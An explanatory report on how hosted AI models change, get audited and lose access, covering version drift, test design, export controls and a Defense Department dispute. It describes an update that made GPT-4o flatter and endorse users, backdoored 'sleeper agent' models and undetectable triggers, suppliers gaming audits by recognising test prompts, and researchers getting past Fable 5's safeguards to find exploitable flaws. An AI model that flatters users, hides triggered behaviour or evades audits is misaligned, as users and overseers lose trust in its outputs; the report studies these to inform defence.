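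An agency cannot assume that these facts about Claude Gov on the department's own systems hold for every model it uses. Some NSA analysts, for example, lost access to Mythos 5 in June. Even with Claude Gov, isolation prevents silent changes after delivery, but the customer still has to judge each new model. According to the department's later filings, its remaining worry was that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update containing hidden harmful behaviour. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings the user cannot see.

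### How a hosted model changes without the customer acting

On a hosted service, the simplest change a vendor can make is to point an existing model name to a different model. In June 2023 OpenAI announced that the names "gpt-4" and "gpt-3.5-turbo" would switch to newer versions on 27 June. From that day, a program that used either name got a different model, even though its code hadn't changed. Developers who had read the announcement could still request the older version by its dated name.

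On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without announcing the change beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update made the model noticeably more flattering and more inclined to endorse whatever users told it, including their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had both gone well. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway. Late on 27 April it changed the system instructions to reduce the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

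Most of that episode took place in a consumer product, but two details matter to any customer. The vendor's tests missed a change that ordinary users noticed within days, and the vendor's first fix was another unannounced change, this time to the model's instructions.

Changing a model's instructions can alter its behaviour in minutes, even though its weights stay the same. In May 2025 someone at xAI made an unauthorised change to the instructions for Grok, the company's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. A sensible-looking instruction can also make a tool slightly worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes an instruction, added on 16 April, for the company's programming tool to keep its answers short. Wider testing then showed a 3% drop on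 one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Filters and rerouting, such as Fable 5's, have similar effects. In September 2025 OpenAI began switching some emotionally sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model, one message at a time. It had announced the plan early that month, but many users only discovered it when the tone of the replies changed. A customer whose work falls near the edge of a filter may get a strong answer one day and a weaker answer to a similar question the next, depending on the wording.

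Some changes are faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping errors in the systems that served its models. From 5 August, one error sent 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made this worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Users sent to the wrong server tended to be sent there again, so one user could get several poor answers in a row while a colleague noticed nothing.

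The second error, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that prepares a program to run on a particular chip. The fault sometimes made the model drop the most likely next word. These two errors affected only Anthropic's own service. The routing error also reached the cloud platforms, but only slightly, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock.

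Anthropic wrote that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand or the time of day, and its explanation of the faults is detailed enough to be believable. It also explained why the faults took weeks to find. Its tests did not capture the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. So a customer that forbids the vendor to read its prompts gains confidentiality but may wait longer for faults to be found and repaired. Many customers with sensitive data will gladly accept that drawback.

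Vendors eventually retire every model they host. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would retire two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 that October. Customers can at least see when a model has been retired, because requests to the old name fail, but a customer that has not tested a replacement must then accept whatever behaviour the next version has. Upgrading early can also help a red team find more flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the flaws in a test built on known vulnerabilities, against 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, so a team that stayed on the older version for stability would miss some it could have caught.

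### Pinning a version and keeping a private test

The usual defence against model names that move to new versions is version pinning, which fixes a deployment to one named version until the customer decides to update. Pinning works well against the kind of switch that OpenAI made in June 2023, but it does not prevent failures like the routing error of August 2025, when some requests from customers who had specified the right version of Sonnet 4 went to badly configured servers. A pin normally fixes the weights, but the filters, the vendor's instructions and the software that runs the model can still change.

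Some vendors also indicate when they have changed the system behind a model. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI began returning a short code with each answer that was supposed to change when the company altered that system. Such a code is useful for tracing a problem, but the vendor decides which alterations change it.

A customer therefore needs tests of its own. If it asks the same question every day, a single changed answer is weak evidence that the model has changed, because the same model often gives different answers to the same question. Models usually pick each word partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, small differences in how a server groups requests can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and colleagues at Thinking Machines, 2025) reports a test that sent an open model the same request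 about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness turned off. The model gave 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens.

The customer can collect a set of tasks from its own work, with a clear rule for marking each answer, and measure how often the model succeeds. The set should include requests that the model ought to refuse and legitimate requests that come close to a filter, since a change in safeguards will affect these first. It should also record the form of the answers, because a program that expects a plain number may fail if a new version puts the number in a sentence.

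Customers keep the test set private because a model may have seen public test questions in training, in which case its score reflects memorised answers. On a hosted service, the vendor still receives every test question and may keep it for weeks. To limit this exposure, a customer can regularly replace part of the set and mix the test questions with its normal traffic. Mixing them also makes it harder for anyone to treat the tests specially.

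*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) shows why the marking rule needs care. The paper compares the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In its first version, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made its best model worse.

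The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised these tests in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that had only changed its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime" would appear to have lost all its ability. The programs had failed mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as errors. When Chen and his colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, GPT-4's score still fell sharply, from 84% to 51%. A model that gave the same answer every time would score about 51%.

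The critics were right that the numbers did not measure a general loss of ability, but a company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would still have had a broken product in June. For a customer, testing whether the model still does the work it needs is more useful than judging whether the model has become more or less intelligent.

### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose a bank uses a model to summarise suspicious payments, and a reviewer marks each summary as acceptable or not. The present version succeeds on 90% of tasks, and the bank wants to know whether a new version has dropped to 85%. It plans to test each version on a separate random sample of tasks, and it must choose how often it is willing to be wrong. A common choice is 5% two-sided significance, which means the test will report a difference, in either direction, one time in twenty when nothing has changed. This is usually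 paired with 80% power, which means the test will detect a true fall to 85% four times in five.

Write p₁ for the old success rate, p₂ for the new one and p̄ for their average. The number of tasks needed for each version, n, is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.8416 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.8416 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.85, the numerator is about 1.714 and the denominator is 0.0025, which gives 686 tasks per version, or 1,372 in all. To detect a fall to 80%, which is twice as large, the bank needs only about 199 tasks per version, less than a third as many.

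A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each summary would need almost 230 hours to mark 1,372. The bank can save some of this time by giving both versions the same tasks, because tasks that both get right don't help measure the difference between them. If the old version alone succeeded on 8% of tasks and the new version alone on 3%, a test designed for such pairs would need about 343 tasks. The bank should keep the old version's answers, since it cannot collect more once that version is retired. It could also have another model do the marking, which is much cheaper, but then it has to be sure that the marking model has not changed as well.

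If the bank tests every week at the 5% level, it should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the model never changes, and staff who have investigated several for nothing will tend to ignore the next. A stricter threshold of 0.1% would reduce that to about one every nineteen years, but the separate-sample test would then need nearly 1,500 tasks per version. A reasonable compromise is a small weekly test, followed by a larger one when the result looks bad.

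The same arithmetic shows why Anthropic's routing error was so hard to see from outside. Anthropic did not publish the error's effect on success rates, but it might, for example, have cut a customer's rate from 90% to 60% on the affected requests. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the overall rate would then have been about 85%, and the customer would have needed to run nearly 700 tasks within that hour to have a good chance of noticing. When only 0.8% of requests were affected, the rate would have fallen by about a quarter of a percentage point, which would take roughly 250,000 tasks per version to detect. For a small, scattered fault, user complaints may well work better than a monthly test, particularly if the customer records the exact time of each bad answer so that the vendor can trace it.

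### Comparing the answers themselves

Pass-or-fail marks throw away most of the information in an answer. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a method that compares the texts directly to test whether two collections of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. They were concerned that companies serving open models such as Meta's Llama sometimes save money by storing the weights less precisely, or alter the model in other ways, without telling customers.

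In this method, the tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under test, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and measures how similar the answers are. One simple measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. If both collections come from the same model, answers should be about as similar between collections as within them. The test statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity within the first collection, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. To decide whether the result is larger than chance would produce, the tester pools the answers, divides them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates the statistic each time. If there is a real difference, the original statistic will be larger than nearly all of the recalculated ones.

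The best version of this test detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4%, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and her colleagues then applied it to commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed in pattern from those produced by the weights Meta had published. An unannounced engineering choice can also alter the pattern, so the result does not mean that the 11 companies were cheating or that their answers were worse. But customers who chose a service by the model's name often got something slightly different.

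A customer of Claude or GPT cannot repeat the study in this form because it has no trusted copy of the weights. It can detect a change by comparing this month's answers with last month's, but the comparison will not reveal an alteration the vendor made before last month's answers were collected.

Later audits have examined suppliers that try to avoid detection. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several detection methods against a supplier that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Methods that relied only on the text had trouble recognising a lower-precision copy of the same model. They also lost much of their power when the supplier used the cheaper model for only some answers. A supplier that recognised the test questions could use the promised model for those and the cheaper one for everything else. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based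 Uniformity Test* (2025) partly addresses this by sending each prompt only once, so that the audit looks more like normal use. It too requires a trusted copy for comparison.

Some services also return the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens, which reveal far more than the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer, Taïani and colleagues repeatedly requested a single token of output and averaged the probabilities. They could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, the vendor decides whether to supply the probabilities. A partner negotiating access to a restricted model could reasonably ask for them, but a vendor may refuse because the probabilities also help rivals copy its model.

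The clearest evidence of outright model substitution comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that claimed to sell access to leading models outside the vendors' channels, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. In an audit of three of these services, performance differed from the official service by as much as 47 percentage points, and about 46% of model identity tests failed. A partner in a restricted programme would have no reason to buy from such a seller, but its contractors might, particularly where the official service is unavailable. These results are weak evidence about vendors serving their own models, because those vendors have a reputation to lose and, in a vetted programme, know who the customer is.

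### Behaviour that a sample does not contain

Every method described so far relies on a sample of the model's behaviour, which reveals little about rare events. If a change affects one request in 10,000, a test of 686 typical tasks has only about a 7% chance of including an affected request. If the model completed all 686 tasks perfectly, the bank could be fairly confident that the failure rate on similar tasks was below about 0.44%. That is reassuring for summaries but much less so for a system that handles a million payments.

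A deliberate trigger is worse, because its designer can choose one that no tester would think to try. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. A customer that tested such a model only with prompts dated 2023 would have approved it. The behaviour survived standard safety training. In some cases, training the model on attacks designed to expose the behaviour taught it to recognise the trigger more exactly and so hide the behaviour better. The researchers planted the trigger themselves, so the experiment does not show that such behaviour arises by accident or that any vendor has done this to a customer.

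Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can hide a back door in it so that no practical number of queries will find an input on which it differs from an honestly trained one. Their proof concerns classifiers, which are simpler than the models in restricted programmes, but there is no obvious reason to expect larger models to be easier to check.

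This makes the Department of Defense's worry about a poisoned update technically coherent. Its evaluators can find a model that is clumsy or refuses too much, and perhaps one that has become biased, but tests that imitate normal work are poor at finding a hidden trigger. But the same worry applies to every AI vendor and to many suppliers of ordinary software, and the district court saw no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. A customer should weigh a danger it can neither detect nor rule out according to what the model is allowed to do. A hidden trigger can do far more harm in a model that acts on a network without supervision than in one that drafts reports for a person to check.

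An isolated deployment allows a more conclusive check of the model's identity than any amount of sampling. Whoever holds the weights file can compute a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the code recorded at approval. If the two match, the model is the one the evaluators tested, though they may have missed something in it. Cai and his colleagues suggest giving hosted customers a similar assurance through special hardware that certifies which model produced an answer. The vendor would have to agree to use this hardware, and the customer would have to trust its maker.

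None of these techniques shows who has read the prompts, because reading them doesn't change the model's answers. A customer can find out only from access records, and on a hosted service the vendor or the cloud provider keeps those records.

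## How access is suspended or withdrawn

A vendor that runs a hosted model can switch it off, though the decision is not always the vendor's. The vendor may enforce its terms against a customer, change those terms, retire a model or decline to offer a new one. A government may also order the vendor to stop supplying a model, or order the customer to stop using it. How much warning the customer gets, and what chance it has to object, depend on which of these happens.

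| How the customer loses the model | Who decides | Usual notice | Where the customer can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor enforces or changes its terms | Vendor | 30 days for most changes; possibly none for a suspension | The vendor, then arbitration |
| Vendor retires or withholds a model | Vendor | About two months in one recent retirement; none for a model it never offers | The vendor, with little to argue from unless a contract promises that model |
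| Government orders the vendor to stop | Government | None in June 2026 | A court, though the vendor's talks with officials may settle the matter first |
| Government orders the customer to stop | A government body with power over the customer | Whatever the order allows | A court, if the customer is a private company; an agency usually has to obey |

### What the standard contracts allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice and the customer to leave at any time. If one side commits a serious breach, the other must give it 30 days to fix the breach. Anthropic can also change the terms. Changes take effect 30 days after they are posted, or immediately if they respond to a new law.

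Suspension can be much quicker. Anthropic may suspend some or all of the service if it reasonably believes that the service is at risk, that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules, or that the law forbids it to supply that customer. It may also suspend service if supplying the customer "would result in a material increase in the cost of providing the Services", or if one of Anthropic's suppliers cuts off something the service needs. This last ground exposes the customer to fourth-party risk. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice but sets no minimum notice period and accepts no liability for the consequences.

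The terms take effect for each customer when it first accepts them or uses the service. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that archives companies' terms, has a copy from 11 May 2026 that includes the suspension clause, so Anthropic had the clause in place a month before the export-control order. As of mid-November, the site's latest copy was from 21 October.

OpenAI's current agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, whose summary in *OpenAI Business Terms* lists three grounds for suspension: a legal requirement, a breach of the agreement or policies, and the need to prevent harm. The previous version, from May 2025, has more detail. Under it, OpenAI would try to warn the customer but could suspend access "without prior notice to the extent reasonably necessary". Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI could not end the agreement without cause. It could do so only over an unrepaired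 breach or the customer's insolvency or closure. Changes that materially affected the customer required 30 days' notice, and most did not apply to an order form that both sides had already signed.

If an OpenAI update made the service materially less useful, the customer had five business days to decide whether to leave. This is a poor remedy for a customer who wants to keep the old service. Leaving may also have been expensive, because any unpaid minimum commitment became due at once unless the customer left "for cause", and the agreement did not make clear whether a reduced service counted as cause.

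OpenAI could change beta services "at any time without notice", and its definition of beta included previews and early access. OpenAI's *Service Terms* still have a separate section for such services. Restricted models often start as previews, so a partner should ask which rules cover a model before relying on it.

Neither company wrote these general terms specifically for restricted-access programmes. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* override its general terms where the two conflict, and a signed agreement can change either. The agreements that individual Glasswing partners signed are not public. Anthropic's Mythos page describes vetting and data retention but includes no procedure for suspending a partner. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Apple has better protection than a small testing firm, though it probably does.

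A customer that disputes a suspension must first try to settle informally with Anthropic. If they cannot agree within 45 days, either side can go to arbitration, in Dublin for most European customers and in San Francisco for everyone else. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed 60 days for the informal stage. In June 2026 Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, so even a customer that complained immediately would have regained access before arbitration could begin.

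Anthropic's terms leave the customer free to ask a court for an urgent order, but they limit compensation. Anthropic caps its ordinary liability at the previous twelve months' fees and excludes the cost of buying a substitute, which would be the main expense for many customers.

### Cut-offs for commercial reasons

In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf, which made a programming tool, had less than five days' notice, its chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained publicly. News organisations had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained access to Claude.

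The vendor apparently restricted Windsurf's access because of who might own the company, not because of anything it had done with the model. Before a merger, companies usually check whether their important contracts will remain in force under a new owner. A customer that depends on one vendor's model should also ask whether the vendor will want to supply the new owner, particularly if the buyer competes with the vendor.

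A change of terms in February 2026 had a milder effect. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a model carry out tasks for its user. Some people ran it on an ordinary Claude subscription by giving it a credential that let it sign in for them. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes an update to Anthropic's consumer terms, effective on 18 February, that restricted this practice and directed users to API keys. They could still use Claude, but they had to pay by usage. The change posed little risk to a company with a commercial contract, unless one of its contractors was doing the company's work on a personal subscription without its knowledge.

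A model's retirement is usually easier to plan for, because the vendor announces a date. A vendor that withholds a new model gives no notice, because the customer never had access to it. Withholding the model can still hurt a customer that has designed its next system around it, and Anthropic's terms offer its services only "as available".

### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, quotes the main instruction: "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

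Under American export control law, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The order therefore covered a Canadian programmer in Seattle as well as one in Toronto. It did not forbid Americans to use the models.

Anthropic nevertheless cut off every customer's access to Fable 5, though its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An American bank with an entirely American staff lost access because Anthropic could not separate it from customers the order covered.

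It later emerged that the order was a response to work by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On the evening of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem, and that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. Anthropic later found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws in Amazon's report.

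The administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could have been right that the problem was small and still have answered a worried government badly. Amazon also sells Claude through its cloud, so a warning from one of Anthropic's own distributors had led to everyone losing the model within days.

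### A disputed legal basis

The law firm Mayer Brown examined the order in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department sends to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. He relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

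Mayer Brown found several things new in this. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. The department had also used a regulation about certain countries to require a licence for foreigners from anywhere.

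The firm did accept that the models' reported abilities gave the worry about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. The legal objections still look substantial, especially the one about remote access, but they were of little immediate use to customers because Anthropic obeyed the same evening, as almost any company would if it might otherwise face a criminal charge.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. Congress was poorly informed about the order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, describes the order's form using public accounts and conversations with experts.

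One customer, the legal-technology company Legion, had software developers in Canada who lost access to the models. It sued on 23 June, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. Mayer Brown reports that Legion asked the court to set the order aside, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later. A lawsuit may well restrain the next order, but it is a slow way to restore access.

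### What is known about the NSA

Anthropic's public statements on the suspension do not mention the NSA. Public information about the agency's involvement comes from anonymous sources.

On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5. One of the two people cited in Defense One said that some analysts had heard on Friday 19 June that they would lose Mythos. That was a week after Anthropic's announcement, and neither source explains the delay. The NSA may have been slow to tell its staff, or it may have had a separate arrangement that lasted a few days longer. The other source, who thought the agency might keep earlier versions, referred to "prior arrangements", which suggests that its access did not all rest on one agreement.

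Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The Economist's defence editor later wrote on X that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. The same official said that the authority of the NSA's red teams depended on Project Glasswing.

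A journalist reported this remark from an anonymous official who was trying to correct an alarming story, so it should carry less weight than a document would. But it is plausible, and it points to a weakness that a customer could easily overlook. A team with trained staff, a secure network and a budget can still have to stop because its permission belongs to a programme that somebody else runs.

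The order's wording did not obviously exclude the NSA's analysts, since the agency employs only US citizens. They seem to have lost Mythos 5 because Anthropic withdrew it from everyone. If other agencies had reviewed the order beforehand, they would have had a formal opportunity to point out that the NSA would lose access.

### How access came back

The vendor and the government negotiated the return of access, while customers could do little but wait. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that senior Anthropic executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, met Lutnick and other officials. People familiar with the talks said officials had promised to lift the restrictions once the government's security concerns were resolved.

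On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second. According to Axios, which saw the letter, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic described them as US organisations and did not say whether the NSA was among them.

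Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. An official worried about misuse could reasonably prefer a more dangerous tool whose users are known.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after access ended, and the company promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms "as quickly as possible". On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad. In a one-line update the next day, it said access to both models was back but did not list the partners. A Glasswing member outside the approved group therefore waited at least 18 days, compared with 14 days for the first organisations cleared.

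Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A customer that had tested the model in its first three days would have needed to test it again. SC Media UK attributes the model's return to a system for verifying nationality, but Anthropic does not mention such a system in its account.

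Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to future models and promised to tell officials quickly about serious ways round its safeguards. This may make another overnight order less likely, since the two sides will have more chance to argue before a release, but it does not oblige the government to give notice of one.

The damage depended partly on how customers had set up their systems. Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs the monitoring company APIContext, told SC Media UK that some automated jobs had switched to the newest model by default and then stopped working, in some cases without anyone noticing. Jobs pinned to an older Claude model would have kept running. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when it was suspended, so the suspension most affected the customers that had adopted it fastest. A similar order against a model in use for a year would probably do far more harm.

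### When the order falls on the customer

A government can also forbid a customer to buy from a vendor without stopping the vendor from selling to others, as the Department of Defense did when it excluded Anthropic from its contracts. The customer then has to switch off a model that may still work. Deploying the model in its own environment doesn't protect an agency from an order by its superiors, and the agency is unlikely to challenge them in court. In the Department of Defense dispute, the vendor brought the lawsuit.

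An order addressed to a vendor can also create duties for its customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that checking who logs in may not be enough to comply. Suppose a company has built a controlled model into an internal search tool. If a foreign employee or contractor types in a question, the tool may pass it to the model, and the company may have made an unlicensed export. An automated agent could trigger the same kind of export without anyone typing a question.

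Anthropic's terms forbid customers to give anyone access where the law prohibits it, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement made the customer "solely responsible" for its compliance with trade law. The June exemption partly solved this problem for approved organisations by covering their foreign employees. Its wording, as Axios quotes it, did not mention contractors, so an organisation that relied on an outside firm's foreign engineers would have needed legal advice before giving them access to Mythos 5.

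### Why a second vendor may not help

Companies usually protect themselves against losing a supplier by having another. This works reasonably well when one vendor has a commercial dispute with a customer, because the vendor's competitors can still supply that customer. When Windsurf lost most of its Claude supply, it could still offer its users Google's Gemini, and it cut Gemini's price to encourage them to switch.

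A second vendor is less useful as a backup when the same authority can restrict access to both. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that on 26 June, the day Lutnick restored some organisations' access to Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners at the administration's request. A company that planned to replace Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 could not have done so unless it was one of those partners.

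OpenAI had received a request rather than an export-control order, and older models from both companies remained on sale. A second vendor would have been a good substitute for summarising documents or writing ordinary code. But members of restricted programmes usually join to get abilities that older models lack, and governments are most likely to restrict those abilities at every vendor at once. Mayer Brown warned that the reasoning behind the June order could extend to any company selling AI products through the cloud, particularly tools that find software flaws.

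Shared computers cause a similar problem. Suppose two vendors' services are each unavailable for 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for about one millionth of the time, or 32 seconds a year. Now suppose both vendors rent computers from the same cloud provider, whose failures cause half of each vendor's downtime. The customer will then lose both services together for more than four hours a year, roughly 500 times as long. These percentages are invented, but a shared cause of failure typically accounts for nearly all the time when two suppliers are both down.

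Buying the same model through two clouds helps a customer if one cloud fails, but it didn't help in June, when Fable 5 became unavailable on all of them.

An open model running on the customer's own computers would keep working if the cloud failed or an American vendor was ordered to cut off service, although it may be less capable. Andrew Bolster, a research manager at the security company Black Duck, told SC Media UK that Gulf states were working together on a strategy based on open models from the French company Mistral and on Chinese technology. Choosing non-American suppliers reduces a customer's dependence on Washington, but the customer's own government may still forbid their use, and the supplier's government may restrict the next version.

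## Whether a vendor's usage limits make it a security risk: two US rulings

The Department of Defense used a supply chain risk designation to order Anthropic's models off its networks in March 2026, after the two sides failed to agree on a usage policy. Two federal courts have since considered whether a vendor can be a supply chain risk because it openly limits what the customer may do with its product. A district court in California ruled for Anthropic in August. An appeals court in Washington, applying a different statute, ruled for the department in September.

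### From contract talks to a designation

Until the autumn of 2025, the department treated Anthropic as a safe supplier. One of its agencies gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy already banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and nobody at the department had called either ban a security problem.

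The two sides then began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Reliability is mostly an engineering question, on which the vendor may well know more than the customer. But a company has no obvious claim to know better than elected officials what surveillance a democracy should permit.

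On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused the term on 26 February.

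The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude in its payroll office. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose such a ban.

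The department completed the paperwork afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here." Later that week the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

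Hegseth had used two statutes at once. They define a supply chain risk in similar words, but the differences decided much of the litigation.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
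| With what purpose or effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its operation |
| Milder measures | The secretary must find in writing that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | The statute does not demand it | The agency must give it, but may delay it in an urgent case |
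| Outcome | District court set the designation aside, 27 August | D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, 25 September |

Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March. Anthropic told the appeals court that it did not receive the determination until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026).

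The two courts disagreed. On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked the orders before it. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war. MeriTalk explained at the time that the two rulings left Anthropic shut out of the department's contracts but free to work for other agencies. Defence contractors could still use Claude, except in their work for the department.

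### The department's fear of an operational veto

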